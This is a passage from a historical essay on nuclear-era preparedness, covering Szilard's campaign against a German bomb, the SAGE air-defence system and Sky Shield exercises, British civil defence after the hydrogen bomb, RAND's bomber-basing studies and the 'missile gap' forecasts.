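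The German army therefore knew about the boron when it ruled out graphite in February 1942. It reported that making purer carbon was practically impossible. American manufacturers succeeded largely because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and the government gave the work the highest priority. German supplies of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940.

The American figure could still have helped Germany. Anderson and Fermi had obtained 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value, though probably through errors that cancelled out. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, had predicted the same number in 1939. If Bothe had seen it confirmed, he might have suspected a problem with his graphite sooner, and Germany might have started looking for a better source up to a year earlier. But it would still have needed hundreds of tons of pure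 graphite, and its steel industry was already short of coke. Weart adds that British scientists also regarded carbon as unpromising, so withholding the number may have misled an ally as well.

Germany's response to the plutonium leak is a useful comparison. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that German scientists read McMillan and Abelson's paper in 1940. The paper corrected an error by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, who had thought a different new element might work in a bomb. Yet the German army's review of February 1942 shows no practical work on plutonium. If Germany made so little use of this clue, one more published number would probably not have made much difference.

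### How close Germany came

Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its uranium project cost about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. They think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and that a few plutonium bombs would have been barely possible if a large project had begun by about mid-1940. In Britain in the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out how a bomb would function. No German physicist did this, so German officials had no basis for approving a bomb project.

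The historian Mark Walker argues that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials available, although the state never made the industrial effort a bomb required. Popp and colleagues reject this, citing the lack of work on bomb physics. In both accounts, Germany was far from having a weapon.

MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone. It adds that this may have mattered little, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. This seems right, and it is a modest result for the most successful part of his campaign.

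### The letter signed by Einstein

While trying to slow German research, Szilard also tried to speed up American research. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and asked Albert Einstein to sign it, partly because Roosevelt knew of Einstein (The Nuclear World, *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*). The letter, dated 2 August 1939, described a chain reaction in uranium as almost certain in the immediate future and a bomb as "conceivable- though much less certain" (text in Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Remembering Szilard*, 2014). It requested government support for a large experiment, according to the Nuclear Museum.

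Roosevelt received the letter in October and approved the small uranium committee. Popular accounts, including the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's, treat this as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, but Wellerstein disagrees. By about 1941 the Americans thought reactors were probably feasible but bombs were too difficult to justify the effort. British scientists had concluded that the United States could build a bomb, but the committee's chairman did not pass on their report. A British visitor then convinced Vannevar Bush that they were right, and Bush took control of the research and pushed it towards production in 1942. Wellerstein doubts the timetable would have changed much without the letter, though he admits that this is speculative and that his interpretation is stronger than most historians'. MIRI also finds that the committee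 does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

### Warning against a bomb that never came

A harsher view is that Szilard warned of a race with Germany when it was making little effort to build a bomb, and that he mainly helped the United States to build one sooner. American planners later made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. On this view, a slower American programme might not have produced a bomb before the war ended, and international control would perhaps have had a better chance afterwards.

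The first half of this verdict is well supported, but the second holds only if the warning had a large effect. If Wellerstein is right about the letter, Szilard deserves little credit or blame for the Manhattan Project. He probably did more to speed up the bomb as a physicist, by helping Fermi build the first reactor and pressing manufacturers for purer graphite. Fear of a German bomb also extended well beyond Szilard's circle and would have existed without him.

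In August 1939 Szilard knew that chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, that Germany had excellent physicists, that the number of neutrons per fission had been published, and that Hitler had just broken the Munich agreement. He could not have known how little Germany would invest, or that its graphite would be too impure. Nor did he know how to make a practical bomb, since physicists were still thinking of tons of natural uranium. His fear of German research soon proved correct. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that the German army had assigned physicists to the problem by September 1939, and that their work was under way when Roosevelt received the letter. Even at Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent, asking colleagues to delay a few papers was a modest precaution.

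Better evidence became available during the war. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through the issues from the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory designing the American bomb, read a newly published German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically. By then the project was so large that such a study would hardly have stopped it.

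## Air defence and civil defence overtaken in the 1950s

Germany never built the bomb that Szilard feared, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence expected. The United States and Britain prepared for a Soviet attack largely by improving on what had worked in 1940. The US Air Force set out to build a much larger version of the British system for directing fighters, while Britain trained volunteers to dig people out of bombed houses. Before either country had finished, the intercontinental missile made much of the American air defence work obsolete, and the hydrogen bomb did the same to British civil defence.

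### Bombers below the radar

In the autumn of 1949 George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), visited an American radar station and found equipment left over from the Second World War and operators with very little training. He complained in writing, and within weeks the air force had put him in charge of a committee on air defence. According to a project history by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of this committee, the committee reasoned that a Soviet bomber would probably cross the Arctic at high altitude, where it could pick up American radar signals before the radar could detect it. It would then descend and fly under the beam. It would need to fly low for only about a tenth of the journey, so it would burn little extra fuel.

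Bombers can evade radar by flying low because the curve of the earth hides them. A radar on flat ground can see a bomber at 40,000 feet from about 280 miles away, but one at 500 feet from only about 30. This distance grows with the square root of the bomber's height, so the radar covers only an eightieth as much area against the lower bomber. In 1950 the only remedy was to put many radars close together. In the first trial network, on Cape Cod in Massachusetts, the radars could be no more than 25 miles apart.

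Hundreds of radars would produce more reports than people with telephones and map counters could combine. Jets also left less time to respond. In 1940, a sighting took 90 seconds to reach the British plotting tables, and an aircraft flew six miles in that time. A jet at 600 miles an hour would fly 15 miles in the same time.

Valley wanted a computer to do the plotting, but the manufacturers he telephoned took him for a crackpot, because no computer on the market could process data as it arrived. A group on his own campus, led by the engineer Jay Forrester, was building one that could. The group had begun the computer, called Whirlwind, for a navy flight simulator, and the navy was about to stop paying for it. In September 1950 the committee tested the idea at Hanscom Field, near Boston. An aircraft flew past a radar, a device converted the signal into digital code, a telephone line carried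 the code to Whirlwind, and the result appeared on a screen.

### From radar echo to interception order

The air force called the resulting system the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. The Dupuy Institute's *The Cold War Roots of the Integrated U.S./Japan/NATO Air Defense Network* points out that SAGE in its early form resembled a scaled-up version of the British system of 1940. The sequence of steps was much the same.

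Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer merged the reports of several radars into tracks. Operators watched the tracks on screens and pointed a light-sensitive "gun" at one to identify the aircraft or ask for more information. The computer worked out which air bases and missile batteries were within range, an operator chose among them, and the centre sent out the order. The computer then kept recalculating the target's position, and the centre sent new courses to the fighters, directly to the autopilot in some later aircraft. Anti-aircraft missiles were a second line of defence against bombers that the fighters missed.

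IBM made 24 computers for SAGE's direction centres. Each weighed 250 tons, contained 49,000 vacuum tubes and consisted of two machines, so that one could take over if the other failed. The two were out of action at the same time for less than four hours a year. The first centre began work in New Jersey in July 1958, and the whole system was in place in 1963. Lincoln Laboratory says SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. Estimates for SAGE usually range from $8 billion to $12 billion.

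### The Sky Shield exercises

In 1960, 1961 and 1962 the American and Canadian air defence commands grounded civil aircraft across the continent for several hours to hold exercises called Sky Shield. In the first two, friendly bombers simulated a Soviet attack. The second, on 14 October 1961, was the largest. It lasted twelve hours and pitted about 250 bombers against fighters that flew more than 6,000 sorties.

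Officials had assured the public that the defences were 99 per cent effective. The results, which stayed secret until 1997, indicated that the defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the bombers. Nearly half of the low-flying aircraft escaped detection. Of those detected, 40 per cent then evaded tracking by changing height or formation, so the defenders could follow only roughly three in ten of the low-flying aircraft. Chaff, the metal strips that bombers drop to create false echoes, confused SAGE so badly that operators went back to plotting by hand. Eight British Vulcan bombers also took part, flying at up to 56,000 feet and jamming the radars, and apparently all of them got through.

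The exercise was hard on the defenders because the attackers knew the system well and SAGE was still two years from completion. But it was also easier than a real attack in some ways, since the defenders' own commanders accepted that Soviet bombers would fly lower.

Intercepting a quarter of the bombers would have been a great success in 1940, because a force that loses a quarter of its aircraft on every raid has less than a third left after four raids, and no air force could sustain that. But a bomber carrying a nuclear weapon has to get through only once. If the defenders stopped a quarter of 250 bombers, about 190 would get through. Even at the advertised interception rate of 99 per cent, two or three would, and each could destroy a city. Nuclear weapons made the weak reading of Baldwin's sentence, that some bombers will always get through, nearly as bad as the strong one.

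On these figures, SAGE might still have saved some cities, and its radars would have given American bombers time to take off before an attack reached their bases. Its builders had hoped for much more, and missiles did not cause the shortfall.

### What missiles changed

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, about ten months before the first SAGE centre opened. Such a missile's warhead travels between continents in around half an hour and comes down at some 15,000 miles an hour. Neither fighters nor the anti-aircraft missiles that SAGE directed could stop it. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that by the time the system was fully working, in 1963, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles.

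Missiles also made SAGE easier to destroy. Its direction centres were above-ground concrete blockhouses designed to withstand a blast pressure of five pounds per square inch. A one-megaton bomb, equal to a million tons of TNT, produces more than that pressure up to about four miles away. An attacker with a few dozen missiles could therefore have destroyed the centres before sending bombers.

SAGE was still useful after 1957. In 1961, the year of the largest Sky Shield exercise, the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, far fewer than Americans had feared, so bombers were still a large part of the danger to American cities. Even once the missiles came, the United States had good reason to keep some radars and fighters. The Soviet Union already owned its bombers, and unopposed they could have flown in at any height and attacked whatever the missiles had missed. SAGE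 ran into the 1980s, but defending against the bombers probably called for a thinner and cheaper system than the one the air force had ordered.

### The by-products of SAGE

SAGE contributed more to computing than to air defence. Whirlwind's first memory used storage tubes that failed every two hours on average. In August 1953 Forrester's group replaced them with magnetic cores, small rings that each stored one binary digit. The memory then failed about once every two weeks, and the machine ran twice as fast. IBM sold a commercial computer with core memory from 1955, and nearly all computers used core memory until 1974.

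The programs also had lasting effects. Only about a quarter of the instructions directly served air defence, and the rest helped programmers write, test and document that quarter. The laboratory had too few programmers, so it turned to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the air force. RAND's programming division soon had 1,000 staff, more than the rest of RAND, and became a separate company.

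SAGE let many distant operators share one record that was always up to date, and this arrangement had other uses. IBM drew on SAGE when it built Sabre, a seat reservation system for American Airlines, in the early 1960s. MITRE, a nonprofit that split off from Lincoln Laboratory, went on to work on air traffic control, which was even closer to SAGE's original task because controllers also need radar reports merged into tracks. Living Internet's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)* describes SAGE as one of the first wide-area networks and an influence on J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded some of the research that led to the internet.

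Whether SAGE's contribution to computing justifies its cost depends on how much of that progress would have happened anyway. Forrester had thought of a three-dimensional memory in 1947 and found a suitable magnetic material in the spring of 1949, before the Soviet test. Engineers elsewhere were working on similar memories, and airlines and banks would have wanted fast computers sooner or later. But Whirlwind was about to lose its funding when Valley found it, and no commercial customer in 1950 would have paid for such a machine. SAGE probably brought real-time computing forward by some years, which is valuable but much less so than creating it.

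Core memory, one of the by-products, was working before IBM received its first production contract in February 1954. Lincoln Laboratory spent somewhat over $20 million a year in the 1950s, so a decade of its work cost little more than $200 million, or around 2 per cent of the usual estimates for SAGE. The rest of the money also brought some benefits, notably IBM's manufacturing experience and the many people who learned to program, but most of it went into blockhouses, radars and telephone lines. The by-products are therefore a strong argument for funding the laboratory and the trial network, but they do little to justify the last dozen direction centres.

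Congress might never have paid for the laboratory without the promise of a working defence. That would explain why the research was tied to SAGE, but it would not make the rest of SAGE a good purchase. At least one person foresaw the by-products. When MIT's president hesitated to take on the laboratory, the air force's chief scientist, Louis Ridenour, told him that whichever state housed it would become a centre of the electronics industry, as Massachusetts did.

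### British civil defence revived

British officials resumed civil defence planning in late 1945, but made little progress until the Berlin crisis of 1948. That year Parliament passed a Civil Defence Act that required local authorities to prepare, and in 1949 the government founded the Civil Defence Corps, a body of part-time volunteers. Grant explains in *Home Defence and the Sandys Defence White Paper, 1957* that officials expected the Soviet Union to have only a few atomic bombs until the mid-1950s, so that it would have to make most of its attack with ordinary explosives.

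If so, the Blitz was a good guide. The Corps had wardens, rescue parties and ambulance crews, and at first it used vehicles left over from the war. It also had a welfare section to feed and house people who had lost their homes, which hardly anyone had planned for before 1940. By March 1956 the Corps had 330,000 members.

Before the hydrogen bomb arrived, officials realised that the Soviet stockpile of atomic bombs would be far larger than they had assumed. In 1953 a working party estimated that an attack would kill 1.3 million people, more than twenty times the number of British civilians killed by German attacks in the Second World War. Rescue parties would still have had much to do, because a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki would have left most of London standing.

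### The hydrogen bomb and rescue work

According to Hall (2026), in *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation*, the Nagasaki bomb had the power of about 20,000 tons of TNT, and a hydrogen bomb could have the power of ten million tons. Ten million tons is roughly 175 times the weight of all the bombs that German aircraft dropped on the United Kingdom up to December 1941.

The area a bomb destroys doesn't grow quite as fast as its power. Blast spreads through a volume of air, so the distance at which it reaches a given strength grows with the cube root of the power, and the area within that distance grows with the distance squared. The table assumes the smaller bomb wrecks ordinary houses out to one mile, which is about right for Nagasaki.

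| | Nagasaki-type bomb | Ten-megaton bomb | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power in tons of TNT | 20,000 | 10,000,000 | 500 |
| Radius of wrecked houses | 1 mile | 8 miles | 8 |
| Area inside | 3 square miles | 200 square miles | 63 |
| Distance round the edge | 6 miles | 50 miles | 8 |
| Area for each mile of edge | 0.5 square miles | 4 square miles | 8 |

Rescuers have to enter the ruined area from its edge. With the larger bomb, they would face eight times as much ruined ground for each mile of edge, and the worst damage would be eight miles away through blocked streets. The circle would cover all of inner London, so inner London's own rescue parties would be among the casualties.

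Fallout was a new problem. A hydrogen bomb that explodes near the ground throws up radioactive dust, which the wind carries and drops elsewhere. An American test in the Pacific in March 1954 spread it much farther than anyone had predicted. *Policy and Weapons in the Nuclear Age*, a British pamphlet of the period, said that experts had so far tended to underestimate these weapons.

As a rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two days it is about a hundredth as strong as it was after one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. Someone who stays in a cellar for a week therefore avoids most of the dose. Rescuers who waited that long would find few people still alive under the rubble. Fallout thus made shelter more useful than before over most of the country, but it made rescue much less useful.

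### The Strath report

In the winter of 1954–55 a group of officials and scientists led by William Strath, head of the government's Central War Plans Secretariat, studied what a hydrogen bomb attack would do to Britain. They assumed that the Soviet Union would drop ten bombs of ten megatons each, mainly on large cities and without warning. They estimated that this would kill 12 million people and seriously injure 4 million more, together nearly a third of the population. Blast and heat would cause over 9 million of the deaths, and fallout would cause the rest.

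The estimate of twelve million deaths was twenty times the British forecast of 1937, but it had a firmer basis because the Pacific tests had provided measurements. The number of bombs was still a guess, but an error there would not have changed the conclusion much, since even half as many would have killed millions.

Strath's group recommended moving children, mothers and the infirm out of the cities, building refuge rooms in houses outside the areas of total destruction, and storing food, fuel and medical supplies. Fallout from one bomb would drift 100 to 200 miles, so people in most of the country might have to stay indoors for a week and live on what they had. In the worst areas, the group wrote, "the household would become the unit of survival". The group thought these measures could save millions of lives. Grant puts their cost at about £2,000 million. Shelters accounted for £1,250 million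 of this, or about £25 per person.

The Air Ministry objected that fallout shelters would not protect people from the blast. If so, on Strath's figures, shelters alone could have prevented at most a quarter of the deaths, and preventing the rest depended on getting people out of the cities in time. Evacuation was also difficult because it had to begin before an attack was imminent, but an early order might cause a mass flight to places that were not ready, which Strath's group considered more dangerous than staying put.

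In a note of 25 March 1955, transcribed in The National Archives' *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb*, the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Norman Brook, recommended stopping any preparation that was relevant only to a war with conventional or atomic bombs. He said regional headquarters should be ready to govern by themselves for a time, an idea that Britain had partly developed in 1939. Departments could go on assuming seven days' warning of an attack, although Brook admitted that nobody could be certain of it. He also advised against impressing the dangers on the public until the government could say what protection it would offer.

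### From protection to appearance

The government accepted Strath's reasoning but declined to pay for the shelters. The Home Secretary, Gwilym Lloyd-George, asked for a smaller programme of £628 million over seven years, but did not get even the first instalment of £78 million.

In the summer of 1956 Harold Macmillan, then Chancellor, was looking for £100 million of savings across the government. Walter Monckton, the Minister of Defence, proposed making civil defence much cheaper by changing its purpose. Britain would keep only the measures whose absence might weaken deterrence, such as warning systems, continuity of government and the volunteers, and civil defence would no longer aim to help the country survive and recover. Officials estimated that a survival policy would cost £100 million a year, and ministers settled on £25–30 million. Macmillan wanted to go further and stand the volunteers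 down, but Brook objected that this "would involve admitting Coventry was right".

In April 1954 Coventry's city council announced that it was giving up civil defence because the hydrogen bomb had made it a waste of time and money. The Home Secretary sent in commissioners to do the work at the council's expense. Arnold records in a doctoral thesis on British civil defence that Coventry gave way in August 1955, but that the London borough of St Pancras began a similar revolt in 1957.

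St Pancras could support its position by quoting the defence White Paper of April 1957, in which the government admitted that there was "no means of providing adequate protection" against nuclear attack. Grant traces this sentence to an early draft in which the Ministry of Defence explained why it meant to cut Fighter Command. The ministry wrote that hydrogen bombs could wipe out much of the population of the big cities even if only a dozen Soviet bombers got through. British ministers had thus reached the conclusion about air defence that Sky Shield would later support, and had decided to spend accordingly.

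Ministers continued to describe civil defence as a worthwhile insurance. R. A. Butler, the Home Secretary, told the Commons in March 1958 that studies of the hydrogen bomb were feeding into the volunteers' training (Hansard (1958)). A public booklet of 1957 still advised people to keep a bucket of water or sand ready for fires. This advice would have been absurd near the explosion, but it was sensible farther out, where heat might set curtains alight in houses that were still standing.

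The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was the best test of the plans. The government did not activate them, alert the Corps or tell the public anything about protection. Macmillan, by then prime minister, answered "None" when asked in Parliament what special civil defence measures he had ordered. He may have feared that evacuating cities would look like preparation for war and make it more likely. If so, no prime minister would have dared to order evacuation, the most valuable part of the plans, when it was needed.

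In January 1968 Harold Wilson's government, short of money after a devaluation, put civil defence on a "care and maintenance" basis to save about £20 million a year, and the Corps disbanded at the end of March. James Callaghan, the Home Secretary, argued that the risk of nuclear war had fallen. Officials had warned that restoring the same readiness would take months of intensive effort, whereas the public part of the Cuban crisis had lasted six days.

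The Institute of Historical Research's *Civil defence* (2010), a notice of a later book by Grant, sums up the government's eventual position as an admission that no affordable preparation would make an effective difference. "Affordable" matters because Strath had found that protection would cost more than ministers would pay, not that it was impossible. Even cheap measures might have helped in a smaller attack, or in the large areas that would have had fallout but no blast.

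### Parts that could be reused

| Preparation | What it depended on | After the new weapon |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | Attackers that fly like aircraft | No use against missiles, some use against bombers |
| SAGE's direction centres | Surviving until the bombers came | Easy targets for missiles |
| SAGE's computing methods | Many sources of data that people need at once | Widely reused outside defence |
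| Rescue parties | A damaged area small enough to enter from outside | Little use near a hydrogen bomb |
| Refuge rooms | Being far enough from the explosion | More useful than before, because of fallout |
| Warning posts and regional headquarters | Little about the size of the bomb | Adapted to fallout, and partly kept after 1968 |

SAGE was a more specific preparation than the Corps, yet more of it found another use. Its computing methods solved a problem that airlines and air traffic controllers also had, and firms such as IBM could sell those methods. The Corps's skills would have been useful in any flood or industrial accident, and in 1964 an MP suggested using it for such emergencies. But the government had always justified the Corps by the threat of war, and ministers disbanded the whole organisation when they stopped believing in that justification.

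The hydrogen bomb showed the limits of general capacity, such as rescue parties and ambulances. The Civil Defence Corps could have switched from high explosive to gas leaks or earthquakes without much retraining, but it could not cope with a disaster sixty times as large, in which the rescuers would be among the victims. The Royal Observer Corps, which had tracked German bombers by eye and ear in 1940, adapted better. It moved into some 1,500 small underground posts to report nuclear explosions and measure fallout. Each post only had to measure radiation at its own location, however large the bomb was.

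## American preparation for Soviet missiles

Neither SAGE nor civil defence could have kept a nuclear attack from killing millions of people, so the United States relied mainly on deterring one. To deter an attack, its bombers had to be what strategists call a second-strike force, meaning that enough of them would survive the attack to retaliate. In the early 1950s the United States had far more bombers than the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, but analysts at RAND found that a surprise attack might destroy most of them on the ground.

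### Where to put the bombers

In the summer of 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND to help it choose overseas bases for the bombers it expected to have from 1956 to 1961. Most would be B-47 jets, which could fly to a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Bases in the United States were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet targets, so the air force planned to send its B-47s overseas as soon as war began.

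Bases near the Soviet Union did well when compared by cost and by the number of attacks bombers could fly from them. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered an overseas force that could mount more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from the United States. But these bases were also close to Soviet bombers, so Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, asked how much it would cost to destroy a given set of targets while the Soviet Union was bombing the American bases. In a later outline, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) treated framing the question as part of the analyst's job, and a harder part than building models.

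The analysts compared four ways of using the same bombers.

| Wartime arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Operate from overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Fairly cheap if the Soviet Union used 30 bombs against the bombers, very expensive if it used 120 |
| Operate from overseas bases farther back | Worst of the four: long flights, and nearly as vulnerable |
| Operate from the United States and refuel in the air | Safer, but a campaign cost about three times as much as with refuelling on the ground |
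| Operate from the United States and land overseas only to refuel | Cheapest, and least affected by the number of Soviet bombs |

Refuelling in the air was expensive because longer flights needed more tankers, and some tankers had to refuel others. Reaching a target 3,600 nautical miles away cost three times as much as reaching one at 1,750, and reaching one at 5,200 cost ten times as much. A refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a group of B-47s. Bombers would spend two or three hours at such a base near Soviet territory, so an attacker would have trouble catching them there.

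Bombers based in the United States were also vulnerable. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a Soviet attack using 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47s on American bases, because many bases were too near the edge of the radar network to get enough warning. With adequate warning, losses would fall below 20 per cent. The analysts recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, extending the radar cover and flying the aircraft away at the first serious sign of attack. They wanted to separate this evacuation from the order to attack, so that a false alarm would do little harm. The trigger for evacuation might then be sensitive enough to send the bombers up two or three times a year.

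They also tried improving the overseas bases with more radar, fighters and blast protection. This raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent but lowered the cost of each bomber that survived by 35 per cent. They still rejected it, because the Soviet Union could cancel the improvement by using more or larger bombs, whereas bombers that had already left the base would survive however many bombs fell on it.

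### Shelters, silos and submarines

Evacuation would not work against missiles. In February 1954, two months before the full study appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences they were recommending for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile. Radar near the target might give three minutes' warning, which "would barely permit even prayer". They calculated that about 150 missiles could destroy over 80 per cent of the American bombers.

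They proposed to take advantage of the missile's inaccuracy. If half of all missiles land within a distance C of the target, and a bomb destroys the target from any distance up to R, the chance that one missile destroys it is

1 − (1/2)^((R/C)²)

Because the ratio is squared, dividing R by five divides a small chance by about 25. Wohlstetter and Hoffman expected half the missiles to land within three nautical miles of the target at long range, and gave R for a 500-kiloton bomb against three kinds of target. The table shows the formula's results for their figures and for a missile six times as accurate.

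| Target | R in feet | Chance of destruction, C = 3 nautical miles | Chance of destruction, C = 0.5 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber in the open | 17,400 | 47% | Nearly 100% |
| Bomber in a strong underground shelter | 3,600 | 3% | 62% |
| Bomber in an extremely strong shelter | 600 | 0.1% | 3% |

The strong shelter would cost about $567,000. Nobody yet knew whether engineers could build the extremely strong one. Wohlstetter and Hoffman found that shelters would protect both bombers and missiles on the ground. The first American intercontinental missiles stood above ground, but from 1962 the air force put its new Minuteman missiles in underground concrete silos.

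The right-hand column shows that silos, like the improved overseas bases, work only while the enemy's weapons have a particular limitation. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had said that shelters gave clear protection only against inaccurate weapons, and missiles later became accurate enough to threaten silos.

A submarine at sea does not have this weakness, because even an accurate missile is useless if the attacker cannot find the target. The US Navy began its Polaris programme before the first Soviet intercontinental missile test, and USS *George Washington* left on the first patrol in November 1960 with sixteen missiles. Polaris was a good preparation for a threat of unknown size because it depended on the Soviet Union being unable to track submarines, but hardly on how many bombers or missiles the Soviet Union had.

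Polaris and the silos made it less urgent to fire first in a crisis, though nobody can prove that they prevented an attack. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had warned that a powerful but vulnerable force would make both sides "trigger happy", because each would know that it might lose its weapons if it waited.

The study of bombers stayed useful after missiles arrived because its central question, how much of a force would survive an attack and what that would cost, applied to any weapon. Evacuation on a few hours' warning was out of date within about six years, and refuelling bases mattered less once missiles could cross the Arctic. But the air force adapted the idea of evacuation. By 1960 it kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, the warning that new long-range radars could give of a missile attack.

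### How much the study changed

The study became famous, partly because RAND taught it. It is a chapter in RAND's textbook, Quade's *Analysis for military decisions* (2000). But Wohlstetter and colleagues themselves wrote that air force plans were already moving towards the system they preferred, and that some B-47 groups had recently adopted refuelling bases.

The air force had also been working on the problem of range for years. According to *Bomber*, Meilinger's (2012) history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), an air force committee took it up in September 1947, and refuelling in the air was the obvious solution. SAC, which ran the bombers, had some 800 tankers by the time its commander, Curtis LeMay, left in 1957. The RAND analysts had started from a planned force of about 720 and thought their system would need somewhat fewer. The air force thus accepted that bombers should be based in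 the United States, but relied more on tankers than RAND had advised.

The study did not quickly make the bombers safe either. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) modelled an attack in 1961 by 500 heavy bombers, detected more than four hours before they reached their targets. If SAC responded no faster than it did in 1956, only 12 per cent of its aircraft would take off ready for combat. The report recommended about fifty further measures, which would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. Some officers preferred to rely on attacking first. RAND replied that an American government would need time to decide to do so, and that the bombers would need protection in the meantime.

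Some officers also disputed the analysis. In 1959 an air force general argued in *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that Wohlstetter undervalued overseas bases. Missiles there threatened the Soviet Union, the general argued, so it would have to destroy them before attacking America. This is true, but it also gave the Soviet Union a reason to attack the bases early.

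The wish for a force able to retaliate was older than the study. RAND traced it to a presidential commission of 1948, and the RAF had wanted something similar in the 1930s. The study measured how far the existing force fell short, which probably hastened changes that the air force would otherwise have made more slowly. The navy developed Polaris for its own reasons, so RAND deserves little credit for it.

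### Forecasts of Soviet missiles

American intelligence was right that the Soviet Union would build an intercontinental missile, but badly wrong about how many it would deploy. In March 1957, five months before the first successful test, *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957), an agreed judgement of the American intelligence agencies, described the Soviet missile programme as extensive and of very high priority.

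| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at latest 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers in mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 in mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961, with dissents |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Satellite photographs had shown four launchers in use, at Plesetsk in northern Russia. If those were the whole force, a forecast of 500 for 1961 was more than a hundred times too high. The United States had about forty intercontinental missiles by then, as well as its Polaris submarines and a much larger bomber force.

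Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined RAND in the late 1950s. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls working seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there, when secret predictions of Soviet missile strength were at their highest. He and a colleague, both in their twenties, declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. They believed that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy the Strategic Air Command on the ground, and that only better American preparations would prevent it. He compares this sense of mission to that of the physicists who feared a German atomic bomb.

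Ellsberg writes that the September estimate invalidated nearly all the studies he had read or worked on. He also stopped believing that the Soviet Union was seeking world conquest as Hitler had, because it could have built many more missiles in the only years when they might have disarmed the United States, and it had chosen not to. He is persuasive about that choice, but his conclusion about Soviet aims goes further than the evidence, since a government with large ambitions might also have waited for a better missile.

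### How the error arose and why it lasted

The forecasters knew much more about what Soviet factories could make than about what Soviet leaders had ordered. In the 1957 estimate, they correctly judged that the country had the industry to produce missiles in series. In later estimates, they in effect assumed that it would. But the first Soviet missile was huge, slow to fuel and hard to protect. The Soviet government deployed only a few and waited for better designs, while building many shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe.

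The "gap" also came from comparing the American missiles already planned with an estimate of future Soviet ones, according to *What was the Missile Gap?*, an overview by the Central Intelligence Agency. The American plans were not final, and they later changed.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an internal talking paper, defends the agency's forecasters. It argues that their estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and attributes the crisis instead to the effect that the Soviet missile tests and space flights of 1957 had on officials, legislators and the public. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to this effect by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". But the forecasters' job was to separate the power of Soviet rockets from their number, and the satellites launched in 1957 were evidence only of their power.

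*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird 2013) notes that the United States had few well-placed human sources in the Soviet Union. According to Gresham, most of what it knew about the country in 1956 came from a few short flights over the border and from German wartime maps and photographs. American U-2 spy planes began long flights over the Soviet Union that July and soon disproved the forecast of a large Soviet bomber fleet. The missile forecast was harder to disprove. Although one photograph could prove that a missile base existed, analysts needed pictures of nearly every possible site to rule out a hundred more. The U-2s had covered only part of the country when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960 and the flights stopped. Satellites returned their first pictures that August, but useful coverage took another year.

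Forecasters were also wary of low numbers because they had expected the Soviet atomic bomb years too late, and RAND's 1956 report warned that intelligence had tended to understate Soviet progress. In August 1960 the air force gave the highest forecast and the army and navy the lowest, which suited each service's case for money. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, provided good evidence that the missile programme was in difficulty. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, says that his material had no immediate effect on the estimates because it conflicted with what analysts expected and they were not yet sure of him.

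### Was the build-up prudent?

The main American missile programmes began before the supposed missile gap. President Eisenhower gave the Atlas missile top priority in 1955, and Polaris was under way by the end of 1956. The alarm of 1957 led the government to expand and accelerate them. That November a presidential committee under Rowan Gaither recommended increasing the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. In early 1961 President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, sped up Polaris and expanded the capacity to build Minuteman.

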